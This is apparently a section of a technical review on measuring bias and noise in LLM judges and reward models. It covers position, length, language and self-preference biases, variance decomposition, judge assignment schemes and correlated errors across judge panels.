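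A reward model has no written policy to revise, so the developer has to vary its training and inputs instead. The developer can retrain it on resampled data with new random seeds and count the pairs in which the preferred answer changes. To check for rigidity, the developer can make one decisive fact in a good answer wrong, without changing the answer's length or style, and see whether the score falls.

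The equivalent for a test suite is to write several correct programs without looking at the original fix, and several with a deliberate fault. The suite should pass all the correct programs and fail all the faulty ones. The only correct program that SWE-bench's construction guarantees will pass is the one its tests were written for.

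## Systematic preferences for length, position, language and a judge's own output

An evaluator whose errors cancel on average can still favour certain answers. For example, a judge that adds half a point to long answers and takes half a point off short ones will favour a wordy model over a terse one. Researchers have reported similar preferences for the answer shown first, longer or better-formatted answers, answers in some languages, and the judge's own answers.

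Most of these preferences could reflect real differences in quality. Longer answers are often more complete, and a strong model's own answers are often better than those of other models. To demonstrate a bias, an experiment has to change the feature without changing the quality. This is easy for position, because the experimenter can swap the two answers, but much harder for authorship, because a different author would have written a different answer.

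### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran such experiments on twelve features. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from 500 pairs of answers for each bias, in which people have marked the better answer. For style features such as length, formatting, citations or an assertive tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. For gender and race, the researchers added a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. Other tests left the answers unchanged but altered how they were presented. One swapped their order, one added a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, and one inserted "wait, wait, wait" between the two, so that the second looked like a correction of the first.

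Rewriting might make the worse answer truly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore judged the rewritten and prefixed pairs afresh, and the researchers kept those on which it agreed with the original human label. They then calculated a bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before the change

Counting only verdicts that were initially correct separates bias from a lack of knowledge. For example, a judge that calculates the square root of 36 as 7 will make that mistake with or without a fake citation.

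The 18 judges ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small open model fine-tuned for grading. Seven of the 18 were reward models, which ranged from 11.4% to 26.6%. A selection shows how much the profile differs between judges:

| Judge | Type | Length | Formatting | Position | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
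| o4-mini | LLM judge | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | LLM judge, fine-tuned | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | – | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% | 35.2% | – | 23.3% |

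Both reward models in the table were 83% accurate on the unaltered pairs, but one was twice as sensitive to bias as the other. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

The BSR doesn't account for random flips in verdicts, so it exaggerates the bias of good judges. After the changes, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became right, and its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong ones became right, and its accuracy fell by 21.5 points. Random flips would go in each direction about equally often, so much of Claude's 10.2% BSR may be instability. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell about ten times as much as Claude's, but its BSR was only three and a half times as high.

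The filter may also have removed some of the most revealing items. It discarded 41% of the race pairs, compared with 21% of the pairs that tested emotional tone. One irrelevant sentence should hardly affect which answer is better, so some of those discards probably reflect the sentence's effect on Gemini's own judgment. The race and gender results are also hard to interpret because the design has no neutral opening sentence for comparison. Reward models reversed between 18% and 55% of their correct verdicts when the better answer began with a statement about race, but some of that effect may be a penalty for any irrelevant opening.

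### Position

JudgeBiasBench tests for position bias by swapping the two answers, which requires no rewriting or filtering. The better answer comes first in the original pair and second after the swap. The BSR ranged from 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 52.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This version of the test detects only a preference for the first answer, because a judge that always chose the second would get every original pair wrong, leaving no correct verdicts that the swap could change.

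The reversal rate, the share of pairs whose winner changes with the order, captures bias toward either the first or the second answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders. The winner changed in 55.4% of cases. This could reflect position bias or guessing on close pairs, and the size of the rate helps to distinguish the two.

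Suppose a judge ignores the order but is noisy, and picks the answer it favours with probability p each time. It reverses if it picks that answer once and the other answer once:

reversal rate from noise = 2p(1 − p)

This is never more than 50%, which it reaches when p is one half. Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. The winner changes if the judge chooses the same slot both times:

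reversal rate from position = q² + (1 − q)²

If a judge's errors are random and unrelated to position, swapping the order of the answers should reverse at most 50% of its verdicts. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%, which such errors can't explain. If it had chosen by position alone, it would have picked the first answer about 88% of the time. Yi 1.5 reversed 53.4%, which is barely above the limit given its 1,164 pairs. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) fall below the limit, so their reversals could come from random errors or position bias.

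The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the preferred answer changes. This cancels a pure position effect, but it doubles the number of calls and discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. With a judge like Gemma 2, nearly four fifths of the comparisons would become ties. Reward models don't have this problem because they score each answer separately.

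Nobody has established why LLM judges favour a slot. Zhou and colleagues suspect habits formed in pretraining, but their experiments don't test this.

### Length and style

To isolate the effect of length or style, an experimenter changes an answer's form and keeps its content fixed. No rewrite does this perfectly, since extra words usually add some information. Length and formatting had some of the strongest effects in JudgeBiasBench. Across all 18 judges, length reversed between 11% and 74% of correct verdicts, and formatting between 12% and 62%. The effect of concrete detail, such as added numbers and technical terms, varied most between judges. It reversed 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 75.1% of those by Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned for grading.

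For reward models, the training data are a plausible cause. If the longer answer usually wins in the human comparisons, a model can lower its training loss by rewarding length, whether or not length was the reason people chose it. Better data seem to help. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a larger and cleaner collection of preferences, had a formatting BSR of 20.4%, compared with 46.8% for an earlier Skywork model built on the same Llama base. The two models may differ in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

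The fine-tuned LLM judges did worse than most of the general-purpose ones, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on grading examples can teach the same shortcuts. This comparison is also rough, because the fine-tuned judges were all small and their size may explain some of the gap.

A judge's preference for a style is a bias only relative to a reference standard. Readers of a recipe may reasonably want numbered steps, and a judge that rewards them agrees with those readers. The preference becomes a problem when the judge scores a numbered recipe with wrong quantities above an unnumbered one with the right quantities.

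### Language

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, a Cambridge team, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), found that evaluators gave higher scores to answers in languages with little training data, even though language models generally perform worse in those languages. The team had four LLM judges and four reward models score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations.

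The LLM judges' average scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Reward models tended to give higher average scores to languages that make up less of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web (rank correlation −0.81). Two further judges showed the same pattern. On the two question sets, average scores differed between languages by 0.55 and 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and by 0.71 and 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B.

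Ordinary validation compares answers in the same language, so it misses a constant added to every Ukrainian score, which leaves the ranking of Ukrainian answers unchanged. The constant matters when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. One Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, but a single threshold accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

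A reward model can acquire such an offset because training uses only the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. The answers are normally in the same language, so the offset cancels out and training doesn't correct it. This doesn't explain why the offset is positive for Hindi.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models' uncertainty explains the differences in scores between languages. They measured each answer's surprisal, which is how improbable the answer is under the reward model's underlying language model, summed over the whole text. Languages with higher surprisal received higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81. LLM judges also gave higher scores in languages where their repeated verdicts disagreed more. Within a single language, however, chat answers with higher surprisal tended to get lower scores, and language still predicted the score after the researchers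 controlled for surprisal. Uncertainty can therefore be only part of the cause. With 23 languages, its effect is also difficult to separate from the effects of other factors that vary with the amount of training data.

A separate correction for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. The rest remains because languages also differ in how widely their scores spread and in which answers gain. Attackers can also exploit corrections by language. When Hindi content was wrapped in English, a standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the lower English threshold, acceptance rose from 50% to 75%.

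### Whether judges favour their own answers

If a judge chooses its own answer over a rival's 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answer may really be better 70% of the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtracted the second possibility using what they called gold judgments, the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is:

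DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

In a Bradley-Terry model, let δ be the true quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the other answer, b the bonus the judge gives its own answer, and σ the function that converts a score difference into a win probability. The DBG score then estimates the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), which is zero when b is zero.

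Subtracting the gold win rate can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The gold win rate was 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers. Qwen looks biased only when compared with the Llama model as judge, which gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0%. The gold votes are imperfect, and matched human annotators on 74% of 100 pairs.

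Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, because the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Random choice is a simpler explanation for the small model's score. A judge that chooses at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score, the difference between the two, is 42 points without any favouritism.

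Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They looked only at items where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for it over a better reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to that reference answer, and asked again:

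self-preference = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

A judge that votes at random on hard questions will do so in both cases, so the difference will be zero. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after the subtraction, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

That average combines experiments in which the effect vanished or reversed with others in which a good deal of it remained. Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers to maths problems with a probability of 30.6%, which was 5.1 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers to general-knowledge questions with a probability of 65.4%, and 23.3 points of that remained after the control.

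The control also reverses the conclusion about size. On AlpacaEval, the set of everyday instructions that Chen and colleagues had used, self-preference was −0.2 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 9.2 for the 14-billion model and 11.9 for the 32-billion model. The smallest models had mostly been guessing. The label "inferior to the reference" doesn't measure how much worse an answer is, so if the other models' answers were slightly better than the judge's, the control would remove too much. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer, so this is less likely to be a major problem.

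In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias by comparing answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers from 20 models, and two answers counted as equal if their average grades differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each model then judged pairs in both orders. To calculate a model's bias, they took the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when both answers came from other models.

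Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. These results suggest that self-preference is not a general feature of LLM judges.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they intended it to. As they define it, every pair of other models' answers enters twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped. A judge that always chooses the longer of two equally good answers, and also writes the longest answers, would choose its own 100% of the time against a baseline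 of 50%, although authorship has no effect on its choices.

The baseline reveals when a judge chooses by position. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a baseline of 0.7%, which means that it picked the same response after the order was swapped in only about 1.4% of cases. Because the model almost always chose by position, its bias of −0.1 points doesn't show whether it is neutral.

Awuni and colleagues asked the question about families of models. None of their judges graded its own answers, but a large Qwen model, for example, graded answers from the Qwen family. The natural comparison is between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others. This comparison mostly measures which family writes the best answers, and it had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability. The researchers instead compared the support that one family's answers received from different judges:

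| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in points | Difference from the natural comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi favour their own model families equally, although the natural comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. The preference averaged 6.7 points across families (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4) and did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human judgements of quality on a subset. Those judgements were noisy, so the control could have missed some difference in quality.

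The study also suggests a possible cause. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since both could result from shared standards for a good answer. But it means that a judge could favour its own output, or that of other models in its family, without recognising the source.

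After controls, judges from these four older open families still prefer their own family's output by roughly 3 to 8 points, and the preference reaches up to about 20 points for some larger models judging their own mistakes. Some models show the opposite preference. No study has yet varied how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed, which would directly test the familiarity explanation.

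### Separating the effects by regression

In everyday evaluations, developers can rarely change one feature at a time, because people and judges have scored answers that differ in length, author and quality all at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a method for this situation. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models each score with a regression that includes the grader as a variable.

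1. Have people and the judge score the same answers. Record who graded each answer, which system wrote it and how long it is.
2. Assume that each grade from 1 to 10 comes from a hidden continuous scale divided by cutpoints. Write φ for an answer's position on that scale and c_j for the cutpoint between grades j and j + 1.
3. Model φ as a sum of effects, and estimate the effects and the cutpoints together.
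4. Compare the fit with and without each effect, then check whether the interval around its coefficient excludes zero.

For one judge, human graders and two systems, a model with the relevant terms would be:

φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂S + β₃L + β₄GS + β₅GL

log-odds of a grade above j = φ − c_j

G is +1 for the judge and −1 for a human, S is +1 for system A and −1 for system B, and L is the answer's length in hundreds of tokens above the average. The coefficient β₁ measures the judge's overall leniency, and β₂ measures the difference between the systems.

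β₅ measures the judge's length bias relative to humans. A positive β₃ would not show such a bias, because longer answers may deserve higher grades. If β₅ is 0.2, each extra hundred tokens raises φ by β₃ + 0.2 when the judge is grading and by β₃ − 0.2 when a human is, a difference of 0.4. For an answer 200 tokens longer than average, the difference is 0.8, which multiplies the odds of a high grade by e^0.8, or about 2.2. If the judge and humans agree on answers of average length, and humans give these longer answers a grade of 7 or more half the time, the judge will do so 69% of the time.

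The coefficient β₄ measures self-preference in the same way. It compares the judge's gap between the two systems with the humans' gap, so a real difference in quality isn't mistaken for bias. With this coding, the difference between the two gaps is 4β₄.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their examples show how to read the results but are not evidence about any real judge. They suggest ignoring an effect if its whole interval lies within about 0.18 of zero on the log-odds scale. The method measures the judge against the human graders, so if they also reward padding, β₅ shows only how much more the judge rewards it, and collecting more data would not change this.

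### What corrections achieve and what they cost

Changing the judge's prompt is the easiest correction. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then used the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among strongly biased models, and they report that the judges could still identify clearly better answers. Their baseline prompt scored each answer alone, so some of the gain may come from comparing answers side by side. Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict is less reliable. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models.

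Another option is a separate detector model that reasons about whether a verdict was biased and, if so, corrects it. This is useful when the developer can't retrain the judge, but the detector also makes mistakes. If bias makes 10% of verdicts wrong, a detector that corrects 70% of those and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct ones fixes 7 verdicts in every 100 and introduces 4.5 new errors.

Training the evaluator has the largest measured effect. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, generated flawed answers with an appealing surface, such as a confident tone or neat formatting, and trained evaluators to reject them. The table compares the results with training on ordinary preference data, and includes accuracy on JudgeBench, a separate benchmark for judges:

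| Evaluator | Training | BSR | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as LLM judge | Ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as LLM judge | With biased examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as reward model | Ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as reward model | With biased examples | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

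Accuracy fell by one to three points on the original pairs and by about four on JudgeBench, although the reward model gained slightly on three other benchmarks. The loss on JudgeBench may be avoidable. For the Llama reward model, the researchers changed both the training objective and the data. When they added the biased examples to a Qwen reward model's training data but kept the ordinary objective, its BSR fell from 33.3% to 14.4% and its JudgeBench accuracy rose by about two points.

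Training may also have replaced one bias with its opposite. Both trained evaluators were more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, by 5.3 and 6.5 points, while none of the 18 judges in the main test improved. In the altered style pairs, the longer, neater or more confident answer is always the worse one, so an evaluator that has learned to mark down those features will gain accuracy. The BSR can't detect this bias because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. A developer can check for it by adding the length or formatting to the better answer instead and counting how many correct verdicts become wrong.

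## Where the random variation in scores comes from

A developer who evaluates the same model twice will usually get two different scores, even if the evaluator has no preference for length, position or its own output. Some of the difference comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time, and some from the evaluator. The developer can measure one source by varying it and keeping everything else fixed.

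| Source | What to change | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The set of questions | More questions |
| The graded model's sampling | The model's answer to each question | More answers per question |
| Repeated judge calls | Nothing: send the judge the same answer again | More calls, or a temperature of zero |
| Prompt wording | The phrasing of the judge's instructions | Averaging over several wordings |
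| Choice of judge | The model that does the grading | More judges |
| Judge version | The release of the same judge | Staying on one release, or rescoring old answers |

Developers usually try to reduce variation by adding questions or repeating calls. In the studies that measured several sources of variation together, the choice of judge accounted for much more of the variation than differences between repeated calls.

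### Splitting a benchmark score into parts

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, treat each score as a sum of five parts. For item i, the model's answer j to that item, and judge ℓ:

score = μ + αᵢ + βᵢⱼ + γ_ℓ + εᵢⱼ_ℓ

Here μ is the average score that a full panel of judges would give the model. The item effect α is high for easy questions, and the generation effect β is high when the model happens to answer well. The judge offset γ is how far a judge's average lies above or below the panel's. The residual ε contains everything else, including randomness in a single judge call and a judge's particular reaction to a question.

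A benchmark score averages over n items, m answers per item, and K judges drawn from a pool of T. Its variance is:

σ_α²/n + σ_β²/(nm) + σ_ε²/(nmK) + (σ_γ²/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

The first three terms shrink as the number of items, n, grows, but the judge term doesn't, because the same judges, with the same offsets, score every item. The last factor corrects for drawing judges from a small pool without repeats. It reaches zero when all T judges take part, because the formula defines the right answer as the full panel's average.

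To estimate these variances, the researchers had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each, and then had the same five models grade all the answers from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance was 0.634 between items, 0.076 between generations, 0.339 between judges and 0.564 in the residual. With one answer per question and one judge:

noise terms = (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564)/80 = 0.016

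judge term = 0.339

The judge term makes up about 95% of the total variance. Using ten times as many questions would cut the noise terms to 0.0016 but would lower the standard deviation of the benchmark score only from 0.60 to 0.58 points.

GPT-5.2 scored 7.91 with Qwen 2.5 7B as judge and 9.71 with Gemini 3 Flash. The 95% intervals were only ±0.16 and ±0.11, because an interval calculated from one judge's scores doesn't include the differences between judges. Each interval therefore greatly understates the uncertainty in the score.

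As with Afrasyab's four judges, a judge's offset is a bias if the developer always uses that judge, and variance if the developer picks a judge at random for each evaluation. Gemini's score for GPT-5.2 is about 0.99 above the panel's average. The judge term, 0.339, is the average of the five squared offsets.

Much of the offset cancels when the same judge compares two models, since a lenient judge is lenient to both. Four of the judges put Gemini ahead of GPT-5.2 by 0.11 to 0.19 points, and GPT-5.2 put itself ahead by 0.47. Across the five judges, the gap between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, less than half the 0.58 for GPT-5.2's score alone. This variation can still change which model ranks higher, because the panel's averages for the two differ by only 0.03.

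### Three ways to assign judges

Suppose the developer can make five judge calls per question. All five judges could grade the same answer, or the model could write five answers, each graded by a judge drawn at random. Zhu and colleagues recommend a round-robin, in which the model writes five answers and each judge grades a different one. They compared these options with a single judge grading all five answers, repeating each procedure 5,000 times on subsamples of the data. The variances below are calculated from the GPT-5.2 estimates and omit the item term, which is the same for every option.

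| Assignment | Variance of GPT-5.2's score | Rank correlation with the panel | Top model differs from the panel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.3406 | 0.716 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.0024 | 0.955 | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.0024 | 0.969 | 27% |
| Round-robin | 0.0016 | 0.980 | 20% |

When all five judges grade one answer, their offsets cancel, but the result depends heavily on whether that answer was lucky. Random assignment covers five answers, but some judges will grade more than others, so their offsets cancel only partly. The round-robin avoids both problems.

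The comparison counts only judge calls. The round-robin also needs five answers per question, while the all-judges option needs only one, which matters if each answer is a long and expensive agent run. With a budget of one call per question, the developer can rotate the judges across questions, so that each judge grades 16 of the 80. The questions should be in random order, or one judge might get all the maths questions.

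A single judge's 51% error rate is about what the individual leaderboards would suggest. Llama 3.3 70B ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, and Qwen ranked itself and Gemini almost exactly level. If Qwen gets the top model wrong about half the time, a judge picked at random will disagree with the panel in 2.5 cases out of five. Even with 50 calls per question, a single judge got the top model wrong about half the time, while the round-robin did so in 0.2% of repetitions.

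The study has no human labels, so all these figures measure agreement with the panel. Gemini and GPT-5.2 nearly tie at the top of the panel's ranking because GPT-5.2 rates its own answers highly. Without GPT-5.2 as a judge, Gemini's lead would be 0.16 points instead of 0.03. The round-robin cheaply reproduces the panel's scores, including any bias the judges share.

Rankings were more stable on MindEval, a test of mental-health support. Using a single judge changed which model ranked first in 20% of repetitions, and the other three options never did. Gemini, the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, was one of the harshest on MindEval, so a developer can't measure how lenient or harsh a judge is on one benchmark and use that to correct its scores on another.

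### Repeated calls and differences between judges

The residual in *CyclicJudge* mixes random variation between calls with lasting disagreements about particular items. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separated the two in a preregistered audit of essay grading, although the date of the registered plan rests on the author's own records. Twelve models each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The audit divides the variance in their scores as follows:

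| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| Judges' average severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays and topics | 15.3% |
| Repeated calls to the same judge | 7.8% |

Differences between essays are what a grader is supposed to detect. The other three rows come from the judges, and repeated calls account for only about a fifth of their total. Most judges were already consistent. The audit measures the consistency of an average of k calls as:

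φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance/k)

Nine judges reached 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed 38% to 100% of the remaining variation, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points.

The 12 judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores, for Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 points below them, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Correlation with the human scores doesn't reflect this 219-point spread, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores came from practice websites that don't identify their raters, so it is uncertain which judges are too strict in absolute terms, but the spread between the judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

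Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets the extremes of 11 judges against a single pair of people. When the audit compared standard deviations instead, the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

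A judge's offset can also depend on how good the essay is. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were harsher, relative to the human raters, on the better essays, and on another set the pattern reversed. Subtracting a constant can't fully correct such a judge's scores, and a round-robin cancels only the average offset.

### Prompt wording and judge versions

Weng and colleagues found that safety judges can change their verdicts when someone rewords the policy. Rewording a rubric can also change which judges grade essays more strictly. Among the 55 pairs formed by eleven judges, a paraphrase of the Portuguese rubric reversed which judge was stricter in about 3 pairs, and a paraphrase of the English rubric did so in about 12. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' scores by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and not all in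 the same direction. An offset therefore depends on both the judge and its prompt.

A new version of a judge can score quite differently from the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and average scores changed in all five. They rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 points from 4.5 to 4.6. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. The smallest change was a fall of 19 points, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, its average score would drop by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The audit accessed every model through Amazon's hosting service, so some of these changes could come from the way the service ran the models.

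The developer can detect such a change by keeping a fixed set of answers and scoring it again after each update. Subtracting each answer's old score from its new one removes the differences in quality between answers, so a small set is enough. Twenty essays would be enough to detect four of the five changes with a probability of at least 86%, while the 19-point change would need about 100. Saving the old scores is important because the old judge may no longer be available. For example, the hosting service withdrew the author's access to Sonnet 4 during the audit.

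### Whether a verdict follows the rubric

A judge that scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict adds another possible source of variation, because the verdict may not follow from the criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured this by regression. With criterion scores f₁ to f₅ and overall verdict o:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + e

Rubric adherence is the R² of this regression, the share of variance in the verdicts that the criteria explain. The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the criteria, and used the higher R². Their judges compared answers to 500 difficult user questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was between 87% and 91% with reasoning turned off and 71% with reasoning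 turned on.

The unexplained variation isn't necessarily random. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion matters for the type of question, so a judge might rightly give style more weight for a poem than for a proof. A regression with one set of weights would leave some of the effect of that difference unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation may also come from the software, which recorded a tie whenever it couldn't read a verdict. Low adherence still shows that the criterion scores poorly explain why a judge preferred an answer.

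Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria, and concluded that the judges could hardly tell the criteria apart. But such correlations would also appear if strong models wrote answers that were better in every respect. Researchers who study human graders use the term "halo effect" for cases where a general impression of the work affects marks that should be separate. To measure this effect, Sunkavalli first removed the part of each mark predicted by the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. A correlation between the remaining parts of the marks suggests a halo effect.

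When LLM judges and two trained raters graded the same English essays, no judge had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone rater. The audit had initially suggested that the judges' halo was stronger, but it had compared their marks on Portuguese essays with people's marks on English ones. The effect can still matter to a student who wants to know whether their grammar or their argument is weaker. Grading each criterion in a separate call roughly halved it among six inexpensive judges, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16.

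### How many votes a panel is worth

Averaging over a panel cancels offsets that point in different directions. It is less effective against mistakes that judges make on the same items. If the errors of k judges each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, then:

variance of the panel's average error = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

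The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would give the same variance. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges reduce variance less than two independent ones would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently. Standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct labels. When all nine judges agreed,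 they were wrong 9% of the time.

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this first dataset and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel can still be useful, because finding the best judge requires labels. Qwen3-32B was best on the first dataset, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on one of the others. A developer who picked one of the nine judges at random for the first dataset could expect an accuracy of 67.5%, which is 4.5 points below the panel's. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, where a judge's "error" may be a reasonable minority view.

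More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. They were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Ten open-weight judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, were 63% accurate on the same pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.18.

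Wrong labels could explain some of this difference. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges whose real mistakes are independent each disagree with 8% of the labels. All three will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.43. The researchers found that adding wrong labels changed little, but they report this for the ten weaker judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

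People often diversify a panel by choosing judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this practice, as it found stronger correlations between models with the same developer or architecture. It also found stronger correlations between accurate models. Among the frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the company made almost no difference to the correlation on RewardBench, which was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

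Even a different kind of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between LLM judges and two commercial decision models, which are cheaper and faster. Possible causes include reading the rubric too literally and awarding top marks too rarely, but the data weren't enough to tell which were responsible.

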